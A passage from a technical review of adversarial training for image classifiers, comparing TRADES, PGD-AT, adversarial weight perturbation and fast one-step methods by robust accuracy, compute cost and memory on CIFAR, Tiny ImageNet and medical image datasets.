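| PGD-AT | WRN-34-10 | none | AutoAttack | 86.07% | 52.60% | AWP paper |
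| PGD-AT with AWP | WRN-34-10 | none | AutoAttack | 85.57% | 54.04% | AWP paper |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | AutoAttack | 84.65% | 53.08% | AWP paper |
| TRADES with AWP | WRN-34-10 | none | AutoAttack | 85.36% | 56.17% | AWP paper |
| MART | WRN-34-10 | none | AutoAttack | 84.17% | 51.10% | AWP paper |
| MART with AWP | WRN-34-10 | none | AutoAttack | 84.43% | 54.23% | AWP paper |
| Pre-training | WRN-28-10 | another dataset | AutoAttack | 87.89% | 54.92% | AWP paper |
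| Pre-training with AWP | WRN-28-10 | another dataset | AutoAttack | 88.33% | 57.39% | AWP paper |
| RST | WRN-28-10 | unlabelled images | AutoAttack | 89.69% | 59.53% | AWP paper |
| RST with AWP | WRN-28-10 | unlabelled images | AutoAttack | 88.25% | 60.05% | AWP paper |

At β = 1, TRADES has 1.34 points higher clean accuracy and 2.10 points higher robust accuracy than the 2017 PGD-AT network. At β = 6, its robust accuracy is 9.57 points higher than PGD-AT's, but its clean accuracy is 2.38 points lower. Increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 PGD steps barely changes TRADES's robust accuracy, which is then 48.90% at β = 1 and 56.43% at β = 6.

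Zhang and colleagues also report that TRADES beats PGD-AT under black-box attacks, but most of the gap is also there on clean images. Against images crafted on an ordinarily trained network, TRADES with β = 1 had 87.60% accuracy and their own PGD-AT network had 84.39%. The TRADES network was 3.15 points ahead on clean images, and the attack lowered each network's accuracy by about one point.

In the AWP paper, AWP improves the AutoAttack accuracy of all five methods. TRADES and MART gain about 3.1 points, pre-training 2.5, PGD-AT 1.4 and RST only 0.5. RST also loses 1.44 points of clean accuracy, so AWP is a poor addition to it. RST may gain little because its extra training images already reduce the overfitting that AWP targets, although pre-training also uses extra data and still gains far more. The extra images help more than AWP does, since RST without AWP is 3.36 points more robust than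 TRADES with AWP, despite using a slightly smaller network.

The AWP paper's results could overstate the gains for two reasons. The paper picks the best checkpoint on the test set separately for each attack. Its TRADES baseline may also be the official 2019 network, which was trained for 76 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0002, compared with 200 epochs and 0.0005 for the AWP network.

### Training settings and the lead of TRADES over PGD-AT

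Weight decay has a large effect on robust accuracy. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* trained PGD-AT and TRADES on CIFAR-10 with several combinations of settings and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. The table shows WRN-34-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255. The batch-normalisation mode is the one used during the training attack.

| Weight decay | Batch-norm mode | PGD-AT, clean / robust | TRADES, clean / robust | TRADES lead |
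|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | training | 85.87% / 46.43% | | |
| 0.0002 | training | 86.14% / 48.72% | 84.50% / 50.94% | 2.22 |
| 0.0002 | evaluation | | 85.17% / 51.54% | |
| 0.0005 | training | 86.07% / 52.19% | 84.04% / 53.83% | 1.64 |
| 0.0005 | evaluation | 87.38% / 51.93% | 85.48% / 53.80% | 1.87 |

According to the study, the different settings in the TRADES code and the code of Rice and colleagues can shift robust accuracy by about 5 points. In its controlled runs, nearly all of that shift came from weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved PGD-AT's robust accuracy by 3.47 points under AutoAttack and 4.52 under PGD-10, and barely changed clean accuracy. Across six architectures, switching the batch-normalisation mode changed PGD-AT's robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points, but clean accuracy was 0.9 to 1.9 points higher in evaluation mode.

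The reason weight decay matters so much is not entirely clear. Networks with a small weight decay learn faster at first and overfit sooner, but earlier overfitting does not seem to fully explain their lower robustness. They were still less robust when the study cut the learning rate at epoch 40, before overfitting began.

TRADES leads PGD-AT by about 2 points in robust accuracy when their settings match, but the gap varies widely when they don't. TRADES with its original weight decay and batch-normalisation mode reaches 51.54%, which is 0.65 points below PGD-AT with the settings of Rice and colleagues (52.19%). When TRADES uses the better weight decay and PGD-AT keeps a weight decay of 0.0002, TRADES leads by 5.08 points.

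Most of TRADES's 9.57-point lead over PGD-AT in the 2019 results probably came from early stopping, which the TRADES code used and the 2017 PGD-AT recipe did not. When both methods use a weight decay of 0.0002 and each keeps its best checkpoint, the lead under PGD-10 is only 2.52 points, although the two comparisons use slightly different attacks.

When both methods use a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES has about 2 points less clean accuracy than PGD-AT and gains slightly less than one point of robust accuracy for each clean point lost. In evaluation mode, its robust accuracy lead is 1.25 points on WRN-34-20 but only 0.31 on ResNet-18, where it loses 2.03 points of clean accuracy. These runs therefore give little reason to prefer TRADES at β = 6 on a network as small as ResNet-18.

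Other settings can hide or imitate a real improvement too:

- Doubling the batch size to 256 without changing the learning rate lowered PGD-AT's accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 52.90%. Doubling the learning rate as well brought it back to 56.09%.
- Replacing SGD with the Adam optimiser cost 5.67 points under AutoAttack.
- Label smoothing of 0.2 added 0.81 points under AutoAttack, which is about half of TRADES's matched lead.
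- Weakening the training attack in the early epochs raised clean accuracy by more than 2 points and cost only 0.54 points under PGD-10, but it cost 2.00 points under AutoAttack.

The study also ran its retuned TRADES with five random seeds on WRN-34-10 and measured 85.49 ± 0.24% clean accuracy and 53.94 ± 0.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with this fairer baseline, the AWP paper's 56.17% is a gain of 2.23 points instead of 3.09.

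### Reruns of both methods in 2026

Two 2026 studies trained PGD-AT with and without AWP in the same code, so they avoid borrowed baselines. Ye and colleagues ran both as baselines for their own method. They selected one checkpoint per run by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which leaks test information, but they used that checkpoint for every measurement instead of choosing a different epoch for each attack.

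In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) studied classifiers that can decline to answer when they are unsure, and also trained TRADES with and without AWP. Many of their columns measure how well a network's uncertainty identifies its mistakes, but the clean-image and AutoAttack columns under "Robustness" report ordinary accuracies. A third column averages these two, so its 70.37% for TRADES with AWP is not a robust accuracy.

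The table gives the means and standard deviations of three runs. The results from Sournac and colleagues use basic augmentation.

| Source | Dataset and network | Training | Without AWP, clean / AutoAttack | With AWP, clean / AutoAttack | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | PGD-AT | 83.00 ± 0.47% / 49.12 ± 0.21% | 82.62 ± 0.34% / 51.07 ± 0.11% | 1.95 |
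| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | PGD-AT | 85.74 ± 0.71% / 51.84 ± 0.33% | 86.13 ± 0.22% / 53.51 ± 0.39% | 1.67 |
| Sournac and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | PGD-AT | 85.11 ± 1.60% / 51.63 ± 0.49% | 85.28 ± 0.81% / 53.57 ± 0.65% | 1.94 |
| Sournac and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.53 ± 0.33% / 52.92 ± 0.35% | 84.89 ± 0.56% / 55.85 ± 0.51% | 2.93 |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-4 | PGD-AT | 53.69 ± 1.37% / 24.42 ± 0.29% | 53.96 ± 0.21% / 25.78 ± 0.23% | 1.36 |
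| Sournac and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | PGD-AT | 60.55 ± 0.38% / 27.55 ± 0.37% | 61.67 ± 0.50% / 29.60 ± 0.37% | 2.05 |
| Sournac and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 60.75 ± 0.39% / 27.39 ± 0.23% | 60.99 ± 1.08% / 28.94 ± 0.15% | 1.55 |

AWP improves robust accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points in every rerun, well beyond the variation between seeds. The gains for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 are close to the AWP paper's 1.44 points for PGD-AT and 3.09 for TRADES, so the paper's lenient choice of checkpoints did not create the effect. Clean accuracy changes little in either direction, unlike on PreAct ResNet-18, where it fell by 3.57 points.

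TRADES's lead over PGD-AT is less consistent. Sournac and colleagues measured a lead of 1.29 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 TRADES was 0.16 points behind with basic augmentation and 0.06 points behind with cutout. They list β = 6 for CIFAR-10, and a different value may suit the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. In Ye and colleagues' results for WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 6 leads PGD-AT by 0.41 points under AutoAttack and by 1.21 points in clean accuracy, but trails it by 1.08 points under PGD-20.

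When Sournac and colleagues trained PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 with cutout, adding AWP raised robust accuracy by only 0.63 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.77. With TRADES and cutout, AWP raised robust accuracy by 3.11 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.23. However, γ was 0.01 in the PGD-AT runs and 0.005 in the TRADES runs, which also had ten epochs of warm-up, so the results don't establish that AWP suits TRADES better. A γ of 0.01 may be too strong when combined with heavier augmentation.

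The accuracy from a single TRADES run can be misleading. In the same study, TRADES with AugMix, an augmentation that blends several distorted copies of each image, averaged 47.71% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 7.76 points. Two runs near 52% and one near 39% would produce those figures. This resembles the instability that causes gradient masking in some TRADES runs, but the spread alone is not enough to identify the cause. Adding AWP reduced the standard deviation to 2.98 points, still about ten times that of most other methods in the study.

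Robust accuracy also varies more between laboratories than within each one. For WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, four sources report between 51.63% and 52.60% for PGD-AT under AutoAttack. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports 53.94% for retuned TRADES, while the rerun by Sournac and colleagues reports 52.92% with the same nominal weight decay. A difference of less than a point between two papers is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

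### Leaderboard positions

On CIFAR-10, the AWP paper reported the highest scores on the AutoAttack leaderboard in 2020, both with and without extra data. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* listed the other leading entries without extra data, which ranged from 52.84% to 53.74% and included the official TRADES network. The study's own TRADES model, retuned with a different weight decay, scored higher than all of these at 53.94%. TRADES with AWP reached 56.17%.

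Later work has reported much higher robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, mainly from networks trained on more images. Cui and colleagues, for example, reported 67.75% in 2025. On WRN-34-10 without extra images, their loss improves on the 2020 AWP result by less than a percentage point.

RobustBench's April 2026 list ranks 38 models on CIFAR-100. Plain TRADES is not among them. The AWP model ranks 30th, with 60.38% clean and 28.86% robust accuracy, which agrees well with the reruns by Sournac and colleagues. The top entry has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, but it uses a much larger network and 50 million generated images. The next table groups the highest entries by network and training data, leaving out ensembles and networks with added components.

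| Network | Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 only | 62.02% | 27.14% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | plus 1 million generated | 61.50% | 28.88% |
| WRN-34-10 (AWP entry) | CIFAR-100 only | 60.38% | 28.86% |
| WRN-34-10 (highest entry) | CIFAR-100 only | 65.93% | 32.52% |
| WRN-28-10 | plus 1 million generated | 62.41% | 32.06% |
| WRN-28-10 | plus 50 million generated | 73.85% | 39.18% |
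| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 only | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| WRN-70-16 | plus 1 million generated | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| WRN-70-16 | plus other real images | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| WRN-70-16 | plus 50 million generated | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The AWP model is 13.80 points less robust than the leader. It trails the best WRN-34-10 trained without extra images by 3.66 points, so about three quarters of the gap is associated with more data and a larger network. Data seems to matter more than size. A WRN-28-10 trained with 50 million generated images is 9 points ahead of a much larger WRN-70-16 trained on CIFAR-100 alone. A PreAct ResNet-18 trained with one million generated images matches the AWP entry with about a quarter as many weights. These entries also differ in method and year, so the table can't isolate either effect exactly.

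The list's "extra data" column does not count generated images, so the top entry has a cross there, and only the note under its title mentions its 50 million generated images. Entries are ranked by the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, not by their AutoAttack score. The second entry adds a component to a network trained with the top entry's method. It scores 44.78% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to that component lowers its accuracy to 42.25%.

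### Newer methods that still use TRADES or AWP

Among the 13 entries that use WRN-34-10 and no extra or generated images, AWP ranks tenth, partly because at least three of the nine entries above it also use AWP. The two highest are versions of the decoupled KL loss by Cui and colleagues, which modifies the TRADES penalty and trains with AWP. Another uses learnable boundary guided adversarial training, a 2021 method, with AWP. It has 62.99% clean and 31.20% robust accuracy, compared with 60.64% and 29.33% for an entry for the same method without AWP. This comparison is approximate because the entry without AWP used a slightly smaller perturbation limit of 0.031.

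Sournac and colleagues independently tested the decoupled loss under the name IKL-AT. On CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, it scored 56.18 ± 0.30% under AutoAttack, about the same as TRADES with AWP. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 1.83 points higher and its clean accuracy 4.10 points higher. The loss may not account for all of this improvement, because the IKL-AT runs also used a higher initial learning rate and a cosine schedule.

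The same paper proposes EV-AT, which has the same structure as TRADES, but the network's outputs represent evidence for each class, so it can express uncertainty more directly. On CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, EV-AT reached 88.16% clean and 55.38% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 3.27 points higher than that of TRADES with AWP and its robust accuracy was 0.47 points lower, again with the higher learning rate and cosine schedule. EV-AT depends heavily on AWP for its robustness. In an ablation with AugMix, removing AWP cut robust accuracy from 56.15% to 49.97% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

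A method can use the TRADES loss and still be less robust than TRADES. TRADES-EMFF, which adds uncertainty modelling to TRADES and does not use AWP, had a robust accuracy of 50.35% in the same CIFAR-10 comparison, 2.57 points below plain TRADES.

ExGrad, the method of Ye and colleagues, builds each weight update from three gradients: one on clean images, one on attacked images, and one on attacked images at AWP's shifted weights. It sets their proportions for each batch and can subtract the clean gradient. A setting R limits how far the proportions can move from equal shares. On CIFAR-100 with R = 0.8, ExGrad's clean accuracy was 3.84 points higher than AWP's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.75 points higher. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, the gain in robust accuracy was 0.47 points, about equal to the spread between runs.

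With R = 1.0 on the same CIFAR-10 network, ExGrad reached 61.77% robust accuracy under PGD-20, 3.25 points above AWP, but only 52.65% under AutoAttack, 0.86 points below AWP.

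## What a training run costs and how the cost can be cut

Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training because every attack step runs a forward pass through the whole network to compute the prediction and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per batch. PGD-AT with a ten-step attack needs 11, one for each attack step and one for the weight update. TRADES needs about 12 because its update computes gradients on both the clean and the attacked images.

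*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 forward and 11 backward passes for PGD-AT, and 12 forward and 11 backward for TRADES. It counts the backward pass of the TRADES update once, although that pass covers two versions of every image. The clean prediction used in the attack adds one forward pass if the code stores it, or ten if the code recomputes it at each attack step.

These counts agree with the estimate by Zhang and colleagues that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. The measured slowdown can be smaller than the counts predict. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed more than twenty training methods in a single codebase. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 100 epochs took 33 minutes with a one-step FGSM attack and 116 minutes with PGD-AT, which is 3.5 times as long. The paper does not state how many steps PGD-AT used,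 but if it used ten, the pass counts predict 5.5 times as long.

Part of the difference is probably fixed work, such as loading images, which takes the same time for both methods. An attack step also takes less compute than a weight update if the code computes the gradient only for the image. If there are ten attack steps and every pass takes the same time, each pass adds about 9 minutes to the run. Ordinary training would then take about 24 minutes, and PGD-AT would be 4.8 times slower. On larger networks, the passes take up more of the total time, so the ratio should be closer to 11.

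### The overhead of AWP

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that AWP adds 8% to training time. The increase comes from one extra pass, which computes the gradient for the weight shift. Going from 11 passes to 12 adds 9%, but some of the training time doesn't depend on the number of passes, so the total rises by slightly less. With the 9 minutes per pass estimated above, the increase would be 7.9%.

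The 8% overhead applies to PGD-AT with a ten-step attack. With TRADES, the weight shift depends on the whole loss, so AWP needs a pass on the clean images and another on the attacked ones. A shorter attack also makes the overhead a larger share of the total. The table gives estimates based on pass counts.

| Attack steps | PGD-AT, without / with AWP | Increase | TRADES, without / with AWP | Increase |
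|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 / 12 | 9% | 12 / 14 | 17% |
| 2 | 3 / 4 | 33% | 4 / 6 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 / 3 | 50% | 3 / 5 | 67% |

Measured times for these combinations are scarce. Pan and Yao tested neither TRADES nor AWP. Teymourian and colleagues tested TRADES but not AWP, and they plotted their training times without listing the values.

More thorough versions of AWP need much more computation. With PGD-AT, ten steps on the weights would take 21 passes, and two full rounds of attacking the images and then the weights would take 23. Neither improved robustness much in the AWP paper.

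### Memory

The number of attack steps hardly affects memory use, because each step can discard its intermediate results before the next one starts. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs, peak memory was 1.39 GB with the FGSM attack and between 1.30 and 1.39 GB with PGD-AT.

TRADES needs more memory than PGD-AT because its weight update has to keep the intermediate results for the clean and attacked images at the same time. Teymourian and colleagues estimate that it needs about three times as much, which may be too high. They give the same estimate for NuAT, a one-step method that also penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, but Pan and Yao measured only 1.4 times the memory of FGSM training for NuAT, on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The factor depends on the implementation, so it is worth measuring peak memory on one batch before planning a long run.

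AWP has to store the original weights or the shift. For WRN-34-10, this takes about 0.18 GB at four bytes per weight, which is small compared with the intermediate results.

If a batch does not fit in memory, the usual solution is to split it, add up the gradients from the parts and then update the weights once. The learning rate and nominal batch size stay the same, but batch normalisation computes its statistics from smaller batches. With AWP, the code should compute one weight perturbation from the whole batch before it computes the final gradient on any part.

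### Epochs and tuning runs

The number of epochs can affect total compute more than the overhead of AWP does. Training with TRADES for 100 epochs takes as many passes as 1,200 epochs of ordinary training. The official TRADES network stopped at epoch 76, which is equivalent to 912 ordinary epochs. In the AWP paper, TRADES with AWP ran for 200 epochs, equivalent to about 2,800 ordinary epochs, or three times as many as the official network. Without AWP, the second half of such a long run is mostly wasted because of robust overfitting.

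Tuning β and γ by testing every combination of four β values, three γ values and three random seeds takes 36 runs. If a 100-epoch run of TRADES with AWP takes about 2.4 hours on ResNet-18, as the timings above suggest, the full grid takes about 86 hours. A shorter plan is to try four values of β at γ = 0.005, then two other values of γ at the best β, and finally two more seeds at the chosen settings. This takes eight runs and about 19 hours, but it can miss the best pair because the best β may change with γ.

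Testing the candidates takes time too. If half of 5,000 held-out images survive AutoAttack, attacking those 2,500 images alone takes 4.75 million forward-backward passes and up to 12.5 million forward passes, counting each image separately. That is roughly as much computation as 16 epochs of PGD-AT. Running AutoAttack on all eight networks would take about as much computation as training one more.

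A value of β that works on CIFAR-10 can fail completely on other data, so skipping the sweep is risky. Teymourian and colleagues used β = 6 everywhere, including on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colon tissue in nine classes. With ResNet-18, TRADES had 18.64% accuracy on clean images and under every attack, with no variation between seeds. The most common class makes up the same share of the images, so the networks had almost certainly learned to predict that class every time. PGD-AT reached 48.41% under AutoAttack. On WRN-28-10, the mean and spread of the TRADES results are consistent with one of the three runs having collapsed.

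### Reusing gradients

Each attack step in PGD-AT computes a gradient for the image and then leaves the weights alone. "Free" adversarial training uses the same backward pass for both. It processes a batch m times in a row, and each time it:

1. Runs one forward-backward pass on the perturbed images.
2. Updates the weights with one part of the gradient.
3. Updates the perturbation with the other part.

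Each batch starts from the perturbation the previous batch ended with. Because training repeats each batch m times, the schedule uses fewer epochs. Teymourian and colleagues ran m = 8 for 10 epochs, or 80 passes per training image. Ten-step PGD-AT would need 330 passes over 30 epochs, the length of their timed runs.

Free training may solve the TRADES objective with negligible extra computation compared with ordinary training, as Zhang and colleagues describe, but its accuracy is lower. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, free training took 28% as long as PGD-AT with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights for the final network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.15 points lower, and its clean accuracy was 7.16 points lower. Teymourian and colleagues found smaller drops on a PreAct ResNet-18, of 3.92 and 1.84 points respectively.

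Free training replaces the attack loop, so it can keep the TRADES loss, but each repeat of a minibatch then also needs a clean pass. AWP combines poorly with free training because it would double the number of passes, and free training is designed to avoid extra passes.

YOPO, short for "You Only Propagate Once", reduces the computation needed for the attack. A change to the image affects the rest of the network only through the first layer's output. YOPO therefore runs a full backward pass to that output, holds the result fixed, and takes several attack steps through the first layer alone. These steps need little computation but are less accurate, because the gradient from the later layers goes out of date as the image changes. YOPO works with both the TRADES loss and AWP, and Zhang and colleagues name it as another way to speed up TRADES. Neither Pan and Yao nor Teymourian and colleagues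 tested it, so its accuracy under current attacks is less clear than that of free training.

### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM needs only two passes per batch, less than a fifth as many as ten-step PGD-AT. But it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rises. In one of Teymourian and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet experiments, the FGSM-trained networks averaged 36.61% accuracy on clean images, 88.21% under FGSM and 0.01% under PGD-10.

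FGSM always moves an image by the same distance, so the network can learn to resist changes of exactly that size. Teymourian and colleagues tested an overfitted network with FGSM perturbations of different sizes, and its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The decision boundary had bent around the points the training attack produced, leaving errors between those points and the clean image. PGD finds these errors because it takes smaller steps.

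Random starting points make the perturbations more varied. FGSM-RS starts from noise within the ε limit, takes one step and clips the result back to the limit. N-FGSM uses noise twice as large and does not clip the total change back to ε. GradAlign instead adds a penalty when the gradients at the clean image and at a randomly shifted copy point in different directions, but this penalty requires a lot of extra computation during training.

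Teymourian and colleagues also proposed PertAlign, a warning signal that costs almost nothing:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos(g, g')$$

Here g is the gradient with respect to the image at the start of the attack, and g′ is the same gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes g for the attack, and g′ needs only a short extension of the backward pass for the weight update. PertAlign is near 1 when the gradient keeps its direction and drops to about zero during catastrophic overfitting. In one run it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. That is early enough to switch to a stronger attack or go back to a saved checkpoint.

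### How SORA adjusts the step

SORA, short for Second-Order Adaptive, uses the same two gradients to choose the size of the attack step. Let p be the sign of g. Moving along p, the loss initially rises with slope ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. After a step of size α, the slope is p·g′. If the loss follows a parabola, its slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p\cdot g'/\|g\|_1}$$

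For example, if a step of 4/255 halves the slope, the loss peaks at 8/255, and a larger step overshoots the peak. If the slope has not fallen, SORA takes the largest step allowed.

In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02 and limits the step to 2ε. It estimates the ratio of the slopes from previous batches, which avoids an extra pass. For each colour value, it then draws a random step between zero and α*. Like N-FGSM, it does not clip the total change back to ε, so some training perturbations are larger than the attacks used in testing.

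The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack. TissueMNIST contains greyscale images of kidney cells, and its limit is 3/255 instead of 8/255. The last two columns give results for a PreAct ResNet-18.

| Training | Passes per batch | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 86.07% / 0.00% | 57.83% / 0.00% | 36.54% / 0.42% | 51.80% / 0.04% |
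| FGSM-RS | 2 | 84.12% / 0.00% | 48.19% / 0.00% | 60.34% / 1.03% | 52.32% / 0.12% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 82.54% / 45.26% | 57.28% / 23.74% | 74.86% / 1.90% | 57.47% / 48.15% |
| SORA | 2 | 83.44% / 44.96% | 58.58% / 23.77% | 84.88% / 35.54% | 58.86% / 47.06% |
| PGD-AT, 2 steps | 3 | 87.27% / 42.69% | 62.96% / 22.29% | 83.49% / 40.84% | 59.40% / 46.75% |
| PGD-AT, 10 steps | 11 | 83.34% / 47.17% | 57.97% / 25.20% | 77.62% / 50.70% | 57.75% / 48.56% |
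| TRADES, β = 6 | 12 | 80.43% / 47.77% | 57.76% / 24.85% | 75.25% / 48.28% | 53.43% / 42.71% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA uses a sixth as many passes as TRADES, and its robust accuracy is 2.81 points lower and its clean accuracy 3.01 points higher. That is a good trade-off for early experiments. On PathMNIST, though, SORA's robust accuracy is 12.74 points below that of TRADES and 15.16 points below that of ten-step PGD-AT.

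Teymourian and colleagues' tables don't fully support their claim that SORA is the only fast method that matches or beats the best results in every setting. On CIFAR-10, SORA is about as robust as N-FGSM and has slightly higher clean accuracy, but its step size was nearly always at the maximum, so it adapted little. SORA has a large lead on PathMNIST, but they used that dataset to calibrate its settings. On TissueMNIST, which they did not use for tuning, N-FGSM is 1.09 points more robust. On Tiny ImageNet with WRN-28-10, N-FGSM is 2.27 points more robust, but SORA's clean accuracy is 6.12 points higher.

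Removing the adaptive step cut PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random steps for each colour value made almost no difference. Tuning N-FGSM's settings raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, still below SORA's. The best settings for PathMNIST lowered N-FGSM's PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%.

Tuning a fast method can use up the computation it saves. Six runs at two passes per batch need more computation than one run of ten-step PGD-AT with the same number of epochs. For an unfamiliar dataset, two-step PGD-AT is a safer way to save time. It needs only 50% more passes than SORA, did not collapse in any of these tests, and was 5.30 points more robust than SORA on PathMNIST.

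### What the FastAT Benchmark adds

Pan and Yao trained every method for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, augmentation and learning-rate schedule, and without extra images. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR and PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, and averaged results over three seeds. Below, clean accuracy comes before accuracy under AutoAttack, and times are in minutes. The final column gives peak memory on Tiny ImageNet.

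| Training | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet time | Tiny ImageNet | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 116 | 85.35% / 44.33% | 59.11% / 21.44% | 476 | 51.37% / 17.04% | 4.47 GB |
| PGD-AT, averaged weights | 117 | 82.36% / 50.49% | 57.62% / 26.90% | 476 | 48.07% / 19.77% | 4.56 GB |
| FGSM | 33 | 69.17% / 37.28% | 39.50% / 16.62% | 135 | 39.99% / 14.87% | 4.56 GB |
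| Free training | 33 | 75.20% / 44.34% | 48.98% / 21.76% | 138 | 36.06% / 13.51% | 4.57 GB |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 78.59% / 47.77% | 53.22% / 24.86% | 136 | 47.50% / 18.79% | 4.56 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 30 | 80.54% / 48.64% | 54.79% / 26.20% | 167 | 43.63% / 18.74% | 6.64 GB |
| LIET | 43 | 80.68% / 49.99% | 50.47% / 26.64% | 191 | 44.80% / 19.88% | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 44 | 79.72% / 49.89% | 56.61% / 26.29% | 187 | 47.89% / 19.55% | 18.57 GB |
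| NuAT | 49 | 80.98% / 50.10% | 52.63% / 14.41% | 255 | 26.63% / 10.20% | 6.58 GB |
| GradAlign | 94 | 79.39% / 47.99% | 54.61% / 25.37% | 599 | 45.43% / 17.87% | 6.76 GB |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT. The methods easily do so against plain PGD-AT, but the paper's baseline is weak. It reaches 44.33%, while *Robust Alignment* reported 46.74% for PGD-AT on the same kind of network. PGD-AT with averaged weights is a better comparison because the one-step methods also use averaging. None of them is more robust than that version on either CIFAR dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET leads it by 0.11 points, which is less than the variation between seeds.

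The best one-step methods still come close to PGD-AT's robust accuracy with much less computation. LIET, which removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting, takes 37% as long as PGD-AT with averaged weights on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy is only 0.50 points lower. It loses more clean accuracy, 1.68 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.15 on CIFAR-100. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from information saved earlier in training, loses less clean accuracy than LIET on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but needs four times as much memory as PGD-AT on Tiny ImageNet. FGSM-RS-CS, a version of FGSM-RS designed to converge more smoothly, is the fastest on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy is 1.85 points lower than that of PGD-AT with averaged weights.

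NuAT has the highest robust accuracy of the one-step methods on CIFAR-10 but falls far behind on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so CIFAR-10 results alone are a poor basis for choosing a method. The weight on NuAT's penalty may explain the gap. Teymourian and colleagues found that training collapsed on datasets with more classes unless they reduced the weight from 4 to 1. With the lower weight, a PreAct ResNet-18 reached 22.13% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, about the same as N-FGSM in their tests.

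Plain FGSM training reaches 37.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark but drops to zero in Teymourian and colleagues' tests. The choice of checkpoint probably explains most of the difference. Pan and Yao kept the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, which can select a network from before robust accuracy collapses. The low clean accuracy of 69.17% is consistent with a checkpoint from early in training.

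Weight averaging adds about one minute to PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. It raises robust accuracy by 6.16 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.99 points. The weak baseline probably exaggerates the gain, but averaging takes so little time that it is worth trying before any method that needs extra passes.

Most one-step methods replace the attack, so in principle they can be combined with the TRADES loss and AWP. One-step TRADES with AWP would need about 5 passes per batch instead of 14. It would also need a larger random start, because the standard TRADES attack begins so close to the clean image that the direction of its first step depends heavily on the noise. Neither Pan and Yao nor Teymourian and colleagues tested this combination, so catastrophic overfitting is a risk to watch for.

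### Fine-tuning a trained network

Starting from a trained network can shorten the schedule. In the AWP paper, a WRN-28-10 that started from weights trained on another dataset needed only 50 more epochs with AWP to reach higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES with AWP reached after 200 epochs from scratch. This saves compute for someone who can download suitable weights, but the 50 epochs don't include the first training run.

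Updating only some of the weights saves memory. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) introduced SAFT, which starts from a network trained on ImageNet without attacks. It runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then selects the weights with the largest totals, about 5% of the network, and freezes the rest.

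Robust accuracy depends heavily on which weights are trained. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, SAFT reached 44.41% accuracy under PGD-20. Accuracy was 11.92% when a random 5% of the weights were trained, and 25.36% when the 5% were chosen by their gradients on clean images.

Wang and colleagues measured the cost on one RTX 4090 graphics card and compared SAFT with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The accuracies below are for PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

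| Training | Peak memory | Time per step | 40 epochs | Clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
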